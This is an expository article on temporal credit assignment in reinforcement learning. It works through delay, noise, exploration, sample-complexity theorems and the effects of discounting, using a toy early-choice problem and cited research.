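# Temporal credit assignment and learning from long-delayed rewards in reinforcement learning

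## What is temporal credit assignment?

Temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a later reward. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Rewards often come long after the actions that earned them, which makes the problem harder. For example, a chess program may win on move 60 because of move 12, but it can't tell that from the result alone.

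Marvin Minsky raised the problem in 1961, using chess and checkers as examples. A game involves a vast number of decisions but ends in plain success or failure, so a learning program needs a way to divide the credit among them. Minsky considered dividing it equally, so that each decision in a task of a million decisions gets a millionth of the credit. This can work where the decisions hardly depend on one another, but Minsky thought systems with such independent decisions were correspondingly weak at solving problems.

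Sutton's doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), addressed the part of credit assignment that concerns time. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, paraphrase this problem as determining *when* the actions that deserve the current credit occurred. In one of Sutton's test cases, the learner pushes a cart with a pole hinged to it left or right. It gets a signal only when the pole falls or the cart hits the end of its track, and the push that caused the failure may have happened many steps earlier. One part of the learning system chose the pushes. The other, now called a critic, used the failure signal to learn to evaluate the situation from moment to moment.

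The word "temporal" distinguishes this problem from structural credit assignment. Structural credit assignment concerns how to divide the credit for one action's outcome among the internal components that produced the action, as Tavakoli explains in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*. In a neural network, those components are the individual parameters.

### The basic vocabulary

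The *agent* is the program that makes the decisions, and its *environment* is whatever it interacts with. At each step $t$, the environment is in some *state* $s_t$. The agent takes an *action* $a_t$ and receives a *reward* $r_t$, a single number that may be zero or negative, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent chooses actions according to its *policy* $\pi$, where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. Training changes the policy. An *episode* is one run of the task, ending at a final step $T$, after which the environment resets. The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, also assumes that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

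The agent's aim is a high *return*, the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. In an episode with rewards 0, 0 and 5, the return from the first step is 5 if $\gamma = 1$, and 0.9 × 0.9 × 5 = 4.05 if $\gamma = 0.9$.

Chance may enter through both the policy and the environment, so the same state can lead to different returns on different occasions. A *value function* gives the average. There are two in common use, one for states and one for actions taken in a state:

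$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,\right] \qquad\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the episodes that policy $\pi$ might produce. $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The agent does not know these values at first and has to estimate them, either from the outcomes it observes or partly from its own estimates for later states (bootstrapping).

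The *advantage* of an action is the difference between the two:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

An action's advantage measures how much better the action is than the policy's average action in the same state. If an agent tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 3 and an action worth 1, the state is worth 2, and the advantages are +1 and −1.

### From returns to a better policy

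The simplest way to turn returns into better behaviour is the policy gradient. Suppose the policy is a neural network with parameters $\theta$. Run an episode. For each step, note the action and the return that followed it, then nudge $\theta$ so that the log-probability of that action rises in proportion to the return (or falls, if the return was negative). Averaged over many episodes, these nudges point in the direction in which the expected return $J$ grows fastest. Without discounting, the formula is

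$$\nabla_{\theta} J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,\sum_{t} G_t \, \nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta}(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Weighting each action's update by the return that follows it is a crude way to assign credit. Suppose a three-step episode gives its only reward, 1, at the first step. The returns are 1, 0 and 0, so only the first action is reinforced. This is sensible because later actions cannot have caused an earlier reward. If the reward comes at the third step instead, the returns are 1, 1 and 1, and all three actions are reinforced equally, even those that had nothing to do with the reward. Averaging over episodes eventually corrects this, because irrelevant actions occur in both good and bad episodes and their updates cancel, but it can take many episodes.

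Many algorithms replace the return with the advantage, and *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula in that form. The substitution subtracts the same amount from the return of every action in a state, which leaves the average gradient unchanged because the probabilities of the actions sum to 1.

### An action's value and its credit

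Many algorithms rank actions by their value, but an action can have a high value without deserving credit. A high value means that good outcomes are likely to follow the action, while credit concerns whether they follow because of it. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small example. An agent has two actions in every state, but only its first choice affects the reward. One option leads to a reward of 1 whatever the agent does next, and the other leads to nothing. After the right first choice, every later action has a $Q$ of 1, the highest possible, even though none of them contributed to the reward.

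The advantage is a better measure because it is zero for all the later actions, whose alternatives are worth exactly as much. But it compares an action's value with the value expected under the current policy. Once the agent always makes the right first choice, the starting state is worth 1, and the advantage of that choice falls to zero even though the reward still depends on it entirely. This is harmless for training, since there is nothing left to improve, but it is plainly wrong as an account of what caused the reward.

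Both quantities also depend on what the agent does later. For example, picking up a key has no value under a policy that never opens the door.

In *On Temporal Credit Assignment and Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam and Griffiths frame credit as the question of how taking particular actions in specific states affects later outcomes, typically the return. The survey defines credit more generally, as any function $K(c, a, g)$ that maps a context, an action and a goal to a measure of the action's influence. $Q$ is one such function, with the state as context, and the advantage is another. The credit assignment problem is then to estimate the chosen $K$ from limited experience.

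Pignatelli and colleagues decline, with good reason, to name one correct $K$. A measure of true causal influence would still hold if the environment or the goal changed, but causes are hard to learn from observed associations. $Q$ measures a statistical association, which is easier to learn and enough for choosing actions in one fixed task, but can fail when the task changes. Other measures, such as the counterfactual advantage, fall in between. The counterfactual advantage is meant to separate the effect of the action itself from luck, meaning both chance events and the agent's later actions.

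### Delay, sparsity, exploration and memory

Tasks with late rewards tend to be hard in several ways at once, and research papers often run the difficulties together.

Delay is the number of steps between an action and the reward it caused. Sometimes an early action leads to reward only if the agent later takes the right further actions, as in the key-to-door task, a common test in which the agent must collect a key to open a door later. In other cases the agent doesn't need to do anything more, and the difficulty comes from the many irrelevant actions it takes before the reward arrives. Most methods give more credit to actions closer to the reward, so they reinforce whatever the agent happened to be doing when the reward arrived.

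A sparse reward is zero on almost every step. Sparsity is separate from delay. A task that rewards every action, but always 100 steps late, has delayed rewards that are not sparse. If only one of a thousand buttons gives a reward, and gives it immediately, the reward is sparse but not delayed. Pignatelli and colleagues attribute the difficulty of sparse tasks to the agent's lack of influence, because in most states its actions don't change the outcome. They use a measure from information theory that compares the distribution of returns given the state and action with the distribution given the state alone. A task is "information sparse" if the two distributions differ very little on average under every policy. By that measure, a task can give a reward at every step and still be sparse if the actions hardly affect the rewards.

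Exploration means finding the reward in the first place. The "deep sea" test in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) isolates this problem. The agent starts at the top left of an $N \times N$ grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right each time. Each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/$N$, but an agent that goes right at every step earns an extra reward of 1. The small penalties therefore lead the agent away from the reward, and an agent that moves at random finds it with probability $2^{-N}$ per episode, which is about one in a thousand on a grid of size 10 and about one in a quadrillion at size 50. Osband and colleagues ran three standard agents, and only the one built for efficient exploration still did well as the grid grew.

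No credit assignment method can help an agent that has never seen a success. Exploration first has to produce some successful episodes, and the method then has to identify which actions contributed to them. In practice, the boundary between these two problems is unclear, because nobody has established what minimum share of successes a given method needs before it starts to converge on a good policy. Pignatelli and colleagues list this as a fundamental open question. A method that looks bad at assigning credit in an experiment may simply have had too few successes to work with.

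Memory is the ability to recall, when acting, something the agent saw long before. Ni and colleagues measure memory and credit assignment separately. A policy's memory length is how far back its actions depend on past observations. The credit assignment length is measured forward in time, as the smallest number of steps over which one must sum expected rewards for the best action to have a strictly higher total than every inferior one. If a task gives a reward only at its last step $T$, its credit assignment length is $T$.

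In another *Behaviour Suite* test, the memory length can be much longer than the credit assignment length. The agent sees a single bit at step 1, then nothing informative, and at step $N$ must choose the action that matches the bit. The reward follows immediately, so the credit assignment length is 1, while the memory length is $N$. An agent with a recurrent network trained to carry information across 30 steps did well up to $N = 30$ but no better than chance beyond that. Agents without memory failed when $N$ exceeded 1.

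The distinction between memory and credit assignment matters in practice. Ni and colleagues gave reinforcement learning agents transformers, the network architecture behind modern language models, and found that the agents could solve tasks that required remembering observations from 1,500 steps earlier. Transformers did not improve long-term credit assignment, however. The experiments used mazes and other simulated tasks, so the results may not hold for large language models, but they are evidence against the idea that a network able to look far back will therefore learn which of its early actions mattered.

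### The early-choice problem

A toy task, the *early-choice problem*, removes most of these difficulties but keeps delay and noise. At step 1 the agent picks left or right. Right adds 1 point to the reward at step 101, and left adds nothing. Each of the 100 steps from step 2 to step 101 also gives a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. These random rewards are independent of one another and of the choice. The agent's actions after step 1 do not affect any reward. The state records the choice, so the agent can see it at every later step.

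Exploration is trivial, since a random choice between left and right picks right half the time. The agent needs no memory, because the state contains the only fact it would need to remember. The agent receives a reward at every step after the first, so rewards are not sparse in the usual sense, though only one action in the episode affects them. The correct values are also known in advance, since without discounting, right is worth 1 and left is worth 0.

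In Ni and colleagues' terms, the memory length is at most 1 and the credit assignment length is 101, because right is better than left only when the sum includes the final step. They estimate similar values for the "umbrella" task in the *Behaviour Suite*, with a memory length of 1 and a credit assignment length equal to the whole episode. The log of a single episode of the early-choice problem would show a hundred noisy numbers, with any extra point hidden by the noise in the last one.

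## Why does a long delay make learning slow?

The early-choice problem would be easy without its random rewards. One episode of each action would give a return of 1 for right and 0 for left, even if the reward came a million steps later. A delay slows learning because of what happens during it, mainly unrelated rewards and further choices that the agent must also get right.

### Noise

Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, derived a formula for the damage that unrelated rewards do. They considered tasks with three phases. In phase 1 the agent can do something that will matter later, such as finding a piece of information, but gets no reward for it. Phase 2 (P2 in the formula) is a long distraction with rewards of its own. In phase 3 the agent can earn a further reward if it acted well in phase 1. Without discounting,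 the signal-to-noise ratio of the policy gradient for the phase 1 behaviour is approximately

$$\text{SNR} \approx \frac{\left\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta\theta]\,\right\|^2}{\text{Var}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t \in P2} r_t\right] \times C(\theta) \;+\; \text{Var}_{\pi}[\Delta\theta \mid \text{no P2}]}$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the parameter update computed from one episode. The numerator is the squared length of the average update, which is the signal. The denominator is the variance of the update. Its first term is the variance of the total phase 2 reward, multiplied by a factor $C(\theta)$ that does not depend on the rewards. Its second term is the variance that would remain if the task had no phase 2.

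In the early-choice problem, suppose that one parameter controls the first choice and that the policy starts at fifty-fifty. With the usual logistic formula for the probability, the gradient of the log-probability is +1/2 for right and −1/2 for left. Without the random rewards, the update would have mean 1/4 and variance 1/16, so the ratio would be 1. The hundred random rewards have a total variance of 100, and $C(\theta)$ is 1/4, so the denominator grows from 1/16 to 25 + 1/16 and the ratio falls to 1/401. Hung and colleagues point out that averaging the updates from a batch of independent episodes multiplies the ratio by the batch size. The agent therefore needs about 400 episodes per update to bring the ratio back to 1.

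A direct comparison of the two actions leads to the same place. The noise in the return has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100} = 10$. After $n$ episodes of each action, the difference between the two average returns has a standard error of $10\sqrt{2/n}$. The true difference is 1, and for that to equal two standard errors,

$$2 \times 10\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = 800$$

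The agent thus needs 1,600 episodes, 800 of each action, to learn with reasonable confidence which action is better. After 8 episodes of each, right has the higher average only about 58% of the time. The number of episodes needed grows in proportion to the number of noisy steps, so a delay of 1,000 steps would require 8,000 episodes of each action. It also grows with the inverse square of the effect, so if right were worth half a point, the agent would need 3,200 episodes of each action instead of 800.

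An agent that knew to look only at the reward at step 101 would face noise with a standard deviation of 1, and 8 episodes of each action would be enough. Even without that knowledge, it could compare the two actions at every step separately. After 32 episodes of each, the gap at step 101 would average four standard errors, and the chance that any of the other 99 steps showed a gap that large would be under 1%. So most of the cost comes from adding up the rewards before comparing them. (This depends on the effect falling on one step. If right added a hundredth of a point at each of the hundred steps, adding up would be the correct thing to do.)

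Subtracting the value of the state, as advantage-based methods do, barely helps. It raises the ratio from 1/401 to 1/400, because no estimate made at step 1 can predict random rewards that have yet to occur. Pignatelli and colleagues note that most of the variance in a return often comes from the part of the episode that is still to happen. Bootstrapping reduces this variance, but errors in the value estimates can then build up along the chain. In Hung and colleagues' experiments, an agent stopped learning when the distraction rewards became more variable, even though their average stayed the same.

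### Exploration

The agent in the early-choice problem tries the better action half the time. A combination lock is harder because random play rarely finds the reward at all. Suppose the agent makes $H$ binary choices and only one sequence opens the lock and gives a reward. Random play gets each choice right with probability 1/2, so it succeeds with probability $2^{-H}$, as in the deep sea grid. It takes $2^H$ episodes on average, about a million for 20 choices and $10^{30}$ for 100. Until the first success, every return is zero, so every policy-gradient update is zero too.

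$H$ is the number of choices that must all be right, which may be far fewer than the steps in the episode. If three such choices are spread over a thousand otherwise irrelevant steps, random play still succeeds one time in eight.

Whether a cleverer agent can do better depends on what it observes before the episode ends. If nothing distinguishes a right choice from a wrong one until the end, every method has to try combinations of actions, and will try half of them on average. In the deep sea grid, by contrast, the agent sees its position. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues analysed a version of this grid in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017). The final cell holds either a treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, and the agent has to learn in each cell which of two actions moves it right. An optimistic agent assumes the cell holds treasure until it learns otherwise, so it moves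 right wherever it knows how. It learns the correct action for at least one new cell per episode, and therefore finishes within $N$ episodes on a grid of size $N$.

Other strategies do badly on the same grid. An agent that follows its current best guess with occasional random deviations needs on the order of $2^N$ episodes to learn the answer. An agent that explores only for immediate information is likely never to learn it. Once this agent knows which action moves right in the first cell, going right again brings a small penalty and no new information on that step, so it avoids that action. Yet random deviation was the most widely used exploration method in reinforcement learning when Osband and colleagues wrote, mainly because the better methods required too much computation in complex tasks.

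### Delayed effects, transpositions and low influence

Pignatelli and colleagues sort the obstacles to credit assignment by task structure into delayed effects, transpositions and low action influence.

Each extra step between an action and its outcome multiplies the number of action sequences that could occur in between. With two possible actions at each step, 10 intervening steps allow 1,024 sequences and 20 allow more than a million, and any action in a sequence might have caused the outcome.

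Credit assignment is difficult when many different histories produce the same outcome, because no single decision is essential and credit is spread thinly. A delivery robot that must cross a district of ten blocks by ten has 184,756 shortest routes, and hardly any one turn determines whether it arrives. Having so many routes makes a good one easier to find, but common algorithms stop exploring after they have found a few, so their value estimates for the others remain poor. The advantage of a turn depends on the values of the alternatives, so its estimate will be inaccurate too, and the robot will cope badly if a street closes.

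Action influence is low when the outcome hardly depends on what the agent does. This can happen because chance dominates, as in a board game decided mostly by dice, or because the goal can be reached from only a few states, as with the lock, where later choices make no difference after a wrong one. The obstacles can also occur together. In the early-choice problem, the one decisive action has both a delayed effect and low influence, shifting the return by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

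### Sparse information

*An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon, 2021) uses a simple example to show that sparse-reward tasks are hard because actions have little influence on the return, not because the rewards are sparse. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step removes the sparsity but gives the agent no more information about which actions matter. This assumes that episodes have a fixed length, since a positive constant would otherwise reward the agent for prolonging them. Subtracting the distance to the goal from each reward also removes the sparsity, but individual moves then change the return almost everywhere, so the agent can learn from them.

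Pignatelli and colleagues took their measure of information sparsity from Arumugam and colleagues, who write it as

$$\mathcal{I}(A; Z \mid S) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d^{\pi}}\left[\, D_{KL}\big(\,p(Z \mid s,a)\;\|\;p(Z \mid s)\,\big)\right]$$

where $Z$ is the return, $D_{KL}$ measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and the average runs over the states and actions that the policy visits. Adding a constant shifts both distributions by the same amount and leaves the measure unchanged. In the original version, the measure has to be tiny only for the policies with which the agent might *begin*, not for every policy.

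The measure reflects exploration as well as credit because it emphasizes starting policies. In a lock that shows the agent its progress, the last choice determines the return if all the earlier ones were right, but a random policy gets that far only once in $2^{H-1}$ episodes, so the average is tiny. In the early-choice problem, the average is tiny because of noise, which leaves the first choice and the return sharing only about 0.002 bits. A low score is therefore a sign that learning will be slow, but it can't be used to tell whether the agent needs better exploration or less noise. Arumugam and colleagues also left open how a learning algorithm could use the measure.

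### Is delay hard in principle?

The calculations so far apply only to particular tasks or ways of learning, so they do not show whether a long horizon must slow learning for every possible learner.

Theorists measure this difficulty by sample complexity, the number of episodes an algorithm needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. By 2018 the known bounds hardly depended on the horizon $H$, even though long horizons were generally considered very challenging. Jiang and Agarwal (2018) suspected that the assumptions behind the bounds had hidden the difficulty. The standard analysis capped each reward at $1/H$, which rules out a single large reward at the end. Jiang and Agarwal proposed capping only the *total* reward of an episode, at 1, and conjectured that the number of episodes needed would then grow polynomially with $H$.

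Wang, Du, Yang and Kakade refuted the conjecture in 2020. For a fixed number of states and actions, their algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows only with the cube of $\log H$, so increasing the horizon from a thousand steps to a million multiplies the bound by 8. Li, Wang and Yang (2021) summarise the proof in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*. Episodes collected under one policy can help to evaluate others, so the number of episodes needed to evaluate a set of policies grows only with the logarithm of the set's size. Wang and colleagues built the set by laying a fine grid over all possible rewards and transition probabilities and taking the best policy for each point on the grid. A longer horizon requires a finer grid and therefore an enormous set of policies, but the logarithm of the set's size grows only with $\log H$. However, the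 algorithm requires an impractical amount of computation.

Li and colleagues then removed the logarithm, showing that the number of episodes need not grow with $H$ at all, but their bound is exponential in the number of states. Zhang, Ji and Du (2022), in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, replaced the exponential with a polynomial. They had earlier published an efficient algorithm with a much smaller bound that kept the logarithm of $H$. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, reduced the leading term to the theoretical minimum. The table gives these bounds for $S$ states and $A$ actions, omitting constants and all logarithms except $\log H$.

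| Result | Episodes needed | With 10 states, 2 actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2020 | $S^5A^4/\varepsilon^2$, times powers of $\log H$ | $1.6 \times 10^8$, times powers of $\log H$ |
| Zhang, Ji and Du's earlier algorithm | $(SA/\varepsilon^2 + S^2A/\varepsilon)$, times powers of $\log H$ | 4,000, times powers of $\log H$ |
| Li and colleagues | $(SA)^{cS}/\varepsilon^5$ for some constant $c$ | $10^{18}$ if $c = 1$ |
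| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | $S^9A^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $8 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Zhou and colleagues | $SA/\varepsilon^2 + S^8A^3/\varepsilon$ | $8 \times 10^9$ |
| Minimum for any algorithm | $SA/\varepsilon^2$ | 2,000 |

These are worst-case guarantees, and an algorithm may need far fewer episodes on a typical task. At any realistic horizon, the early algorithm whose guarantee contains the logarithm has by far the best of these guarantees. The minimum in the last row is the same as for a contextual bandit, where each episode is a single decision with an immediate reward, so by this measure a horizon of a million steps is no harder than a horizon of one once the agent has seen enough episodes.

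A long episode also contains more data, which helps explain this result. If there are only ten states, an agent that acts for 1,000 steps visits each of them a hundred times on average, and every visit gives more evidence about where an action leads. The agent can estimate these transition probabilities and use them to calculate the long-run consequences of each action, without tracing a final return back to individual actions. The theorems are also stated in terms of episodes, not steps. Li and colleagues note that the number of steps needed to find a good policy still grows at least in proportion to $H$.

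The remaining technical obstacle was that the value of a state depends on how many steps are left, so a horizon of $H$ involves $H$ different value functions, and the agent must estimate all of them accurately. Zhou and colleagues used the fact that, when rewards are never negative, the best achievable value of a state cannot rise as time runs out. Rounding the values down to multiples of some small number therefore limits how many times they can change, however long the episode is.

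### Why the theorems and the difficulty are both true

The theorems assume conditions that the hard cases violate, most importantly a small number of states. A task described by 100 yes-or-no features has $2^{100}$ possible states, and an agent may never see the same one twice, so a long episode no longer supplies repeated evidence. The silent combination lock is an extreme case. The agent can tell its situations apart only by the choices it has made so far, so the number of states is about $2^H$, and a bound polynomial in $S$ is exponential in $H$. According to *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs* (2020), even planning with a simulator generally takes a number of queries exponential in the horizon if the number of queries must not depend on the number of states and the task has no further helpful structure.

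The number of states need not be small if the environment has helpful structure. Zhou and Gu (2022), in *Computationally Efficient Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, assume that the environment's dynamics are a weighted combination of $d$ known models, so the agent only has to learn the weights. The guarantee for their efficient algorithm depends on $d$ instead of the number of states, and only logarithmically on the horizon. However, the algorithm needs the $d$ models in advance.

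The cap on total reward also matters more than it seems to. If the random rewards in the early-choice problem are replaced with coin flips worth +1 or −1, which have the same standard deviation, the return lies between −100 and 101. Rescaled to fit between 0 and 1, the benefit of going right is only 1/201, so the agent needs an $\varepsilon$ below about 0.005 to detect it, and $1/\varepsilon^2$ is about 40,000. With 1,000 noisy steps, it is about 4 million. The horizon therefore still matters, because a longer one requires a smaller $\varepsilon$. The theorems are consistent with the 800-episode calculation because they cover tasks in which unrelated rewards cannot accumulate without limit relative to the reward that matters.

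A further condition is that the environment behaves the same way at every step. If the dynamics can change from step to step, the agent must learn a separate set of probabilities for each step, and Zhang and colleagues note that an extra factor of $\sqrt{H}$ in its total shortfall is then unavoidable.

These theorems also assume that the agent knows or observes the reward for each step, but many agents see only a final result. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that learning from the total alone is inherently no harder, up to polynomial factors in the horizon, if the data cover the relevant states and actions well. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that the lack of per-step rewards makes learning from a fixed dataset harder by one factor of the horizon. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement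 Learning* (2025), however, gives tasks with large state spaces in which an agent that sees only outcomes needs exponentially more episodes. The 2026 paper finds a similar increase when the outcome shows only whether *every* step succeeded, as in the combination lock.

Finally, most practical agents do not learn a table of transition probabilities. Policy-gradient methods, for example, are directly affected by the noise in Hung and colleagues' formula. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) traces the instability of language agents in long interactions to this kind of variance, and adds that rare actions make it worse. The slope of $\log p$ is $1/p$, so an action with a probability of 0.001 can produce a very large update. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, points out that the variance depends not only on length but also on the baseline, on how the updates at different steps are correlated,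 and on which episodes the policy tends to produce.

In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), language agents allowed up to 20 interactions per web task learned significantly more slowly than agents with a lower limit. They still ended up performing better on a complex content-management site that required exploration, but there was little difference on a simpler forum site.

*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) describes a small language model trained on simulated household tasks with GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at the same task by their final results. The same action could precede a success in one episode and a failure in the next, so at the peak, over 40% of the updates to actions that recurred in the same state conflicted with one another. The agent's success rate also fell from 76.7% on short tasks to 53.5% on long ones, but this is weaker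 evidence about credit assignment. An agent that got each step right 93.6% of the time would complete 77% of four-step tasks and 52% of ten-step tasks even if training had worked equally well for both.

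## What does discounting future rewards gain and lose?

The discount factor limits how much a late reward can influence an early action, because a reward $k$ steps away keeps only $\gamma^k$ of its weight. In a task with no final step, these weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. This sum gives the common rule of thumb, stated for example in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026), that an agent looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, or 100 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$. The cut-off is gradual, and in that case a reward 100 steps away still keeps a little over a third of its weight.

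In the early-choice problem, the extra point for going right comes 100 steps after the choice. The table shows how much weight that point keeps after discounting. It also shows how many episodes of each action the agent needs to tell the two actions apart, calculated as before, both for this problem and for a variant where the extra point comes after one step.

| Discount factor | Rough look-ahead in steps | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Episodes needed, point after 100 steps | Episodes needed, point after 1 step |
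|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.003% | 48 billion | 42 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 2,550 | 348 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 90% | 885 | 726 |
| 1 | unlimited | 100% | 800 | 800 |

### Less noise and stable values

Discounting reduces variance because it gives less weight to distant rewards. If an action's effect shows up quickly, those distant rewards are mostly noise, and a discount factor of 0.9 cuts the number of episodes needed to learn from 800 to 42. But if the effect comes late, discounting shrinks the effect more than the noise, and learning takes longer with any discount factor below 1.

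The other benefit of discounting is that it makes value estimates converge. Many algorithms compute values with the Bellman update, which replaces the estimate for a state with the expected reward plus $\gamma$ times the average estimate for the next state. Suppose two sets of estimates differ by at most 10 in any state. The rewards are the same for both, and averaging cannot widen the gap, so after one update they differ by at most $10\gamma$. An update that shrinks gaps this way is called a contraction, and repeating it leads to the same values from any starting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this guarantee and finite returns in endless tasks as the mathematical advantages of discounting. Reducing an initial error to 1% of its size takes at most 44 updates of every state at $\gamma = 0.9$, but up to 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999. This guarantee disappears at $\gamma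 = 1$, though the estimates still converge if every episode ends within a fixed number of steps.

### Why a shorter horizon can help when data are scarce

An agent can plan with one discount factor while its designers score it with another. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, tested whether the two should match. They generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, and scored every policy at $\gamma = 0.99$. The planner estimated the rewards and transition probabilities from only 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random steps each, then computed the best policy for the estimated environment, using planning factors from 0 to 0.99. On average, the best planning factor was no higher than about 0.65, and it rose with more data.

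Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward matters, so the planner picks the same policy whatever it believes about transitions. As $\gamma$ rises, more policies become optimal under some set of transition probabilities. For rewards like those in the experiment, the number eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With more candidates, a planner with little data is more likely to choose one that happens to suit the errors in its estimates. If the rewards are known and the planner has $n$ samples of each action in each state, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loss from planning at $\gamma$ is at most

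$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_{\gamma}|}{\delta}}$$

Here $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ is the factor used for scoring, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of candidate policies. The first term bounds the loss from looking less far ahead, and it vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second bounds the loss from errors in the model, and it grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks with more data. The bound is far too loose for choosing a discount factor. For a planner that uses 0.9 and is scored at 0.99, the first term alone is 90 times $R_{\max}$, while no return can exceed 100 times $R_{\max}$. Cross-validation, which tests each factor on held-out data, worked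 better in practice and gave losses close to those of the best fixed factor at every data size.

Lowering $\gamma$ gives the same policy as keeping the higher $\gamma$ and blending the estimated transitions with uniformly random ones, according to *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021). For instance, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.9 is equivalent to assuming the agent lands in a random state on about 9% of steps.

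Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar equivalence for temporal-difference learning, in which the agent updates its values towards its own later estimates. Apart from some rescaling, lowering $\gamma$ has the same effect as keeping the original $\gamma$ and adding a penalty on the square of each value estimate. In their small grid worlds, a lower $\gamma$ reduced errors substantially when data were scarce. It helped less when the data covered the states unevenly, since the penalty has no effect on states the agent never visits. They also trained simulated robots for at most 200,000 steps and scored them without discounting. Factors around 0.99 did best at the maximum number of steps, and lower factors were generally better with fewer steps. An ordinary penalty on the network's weights did about as well as a lower $\gamma$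 in the grid worlds, and was sometimes better and sometimes worse in the robot tasks.

These results don't show that a low $\gamma$ suits tasks with long delays. In Jiang and colleagues' environments, every action gives a reward and leads at random to one of five possible next states, out of ten in total. The effects of a choice therefore fade within a few steps, and little is lost by using a short horizon. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) points out that lowering $\gamma$ is not feasible when the true horizon is long and rewards are sparse.

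### Choosing the wrong reward

In the original early-choice problem, discounting only slows learning, because right is still worth more than left at any $\gamma$ above zero. Suppose instead that left gives half a point immediately, while right still gives a full point 100 steps later. Right gives more total reward, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ it is worth only 0.37, so the agent learns to choose left. More data doesn't correct this, because the agent only learns the discounted values more accurately. After a few episodes it might choose right by luck, but after a million it will choose left almost every time. It learns to choose right only if $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.993.

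Discounting can also lead an agent to choose a gain that a later loss cancels. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, describe a choice between 10 points immediately and a path with rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The path's rewards sum to 0, but at $\gamma = 0.5$ its discounted value is 12.5, so the agent prefers it to the immediate 10. Discounting can even keep an agent from ever reaching its goal. In an example from *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026), reaching the goal takes five steps with costs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while staying away has a cost of 1 per step forever. At a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted cost is 11.4 for the five steps and 10 for staying away, so the optimal discounted policy is to stay away.

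One remedy is to raise $\gamma$. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite environment has a critical value of $\gamma$ above which the best discounted policy also earns the highest long-run average reward. But this value depends on the environment's dynamics, which the agent does not know in advance, and learning becomes less stable as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

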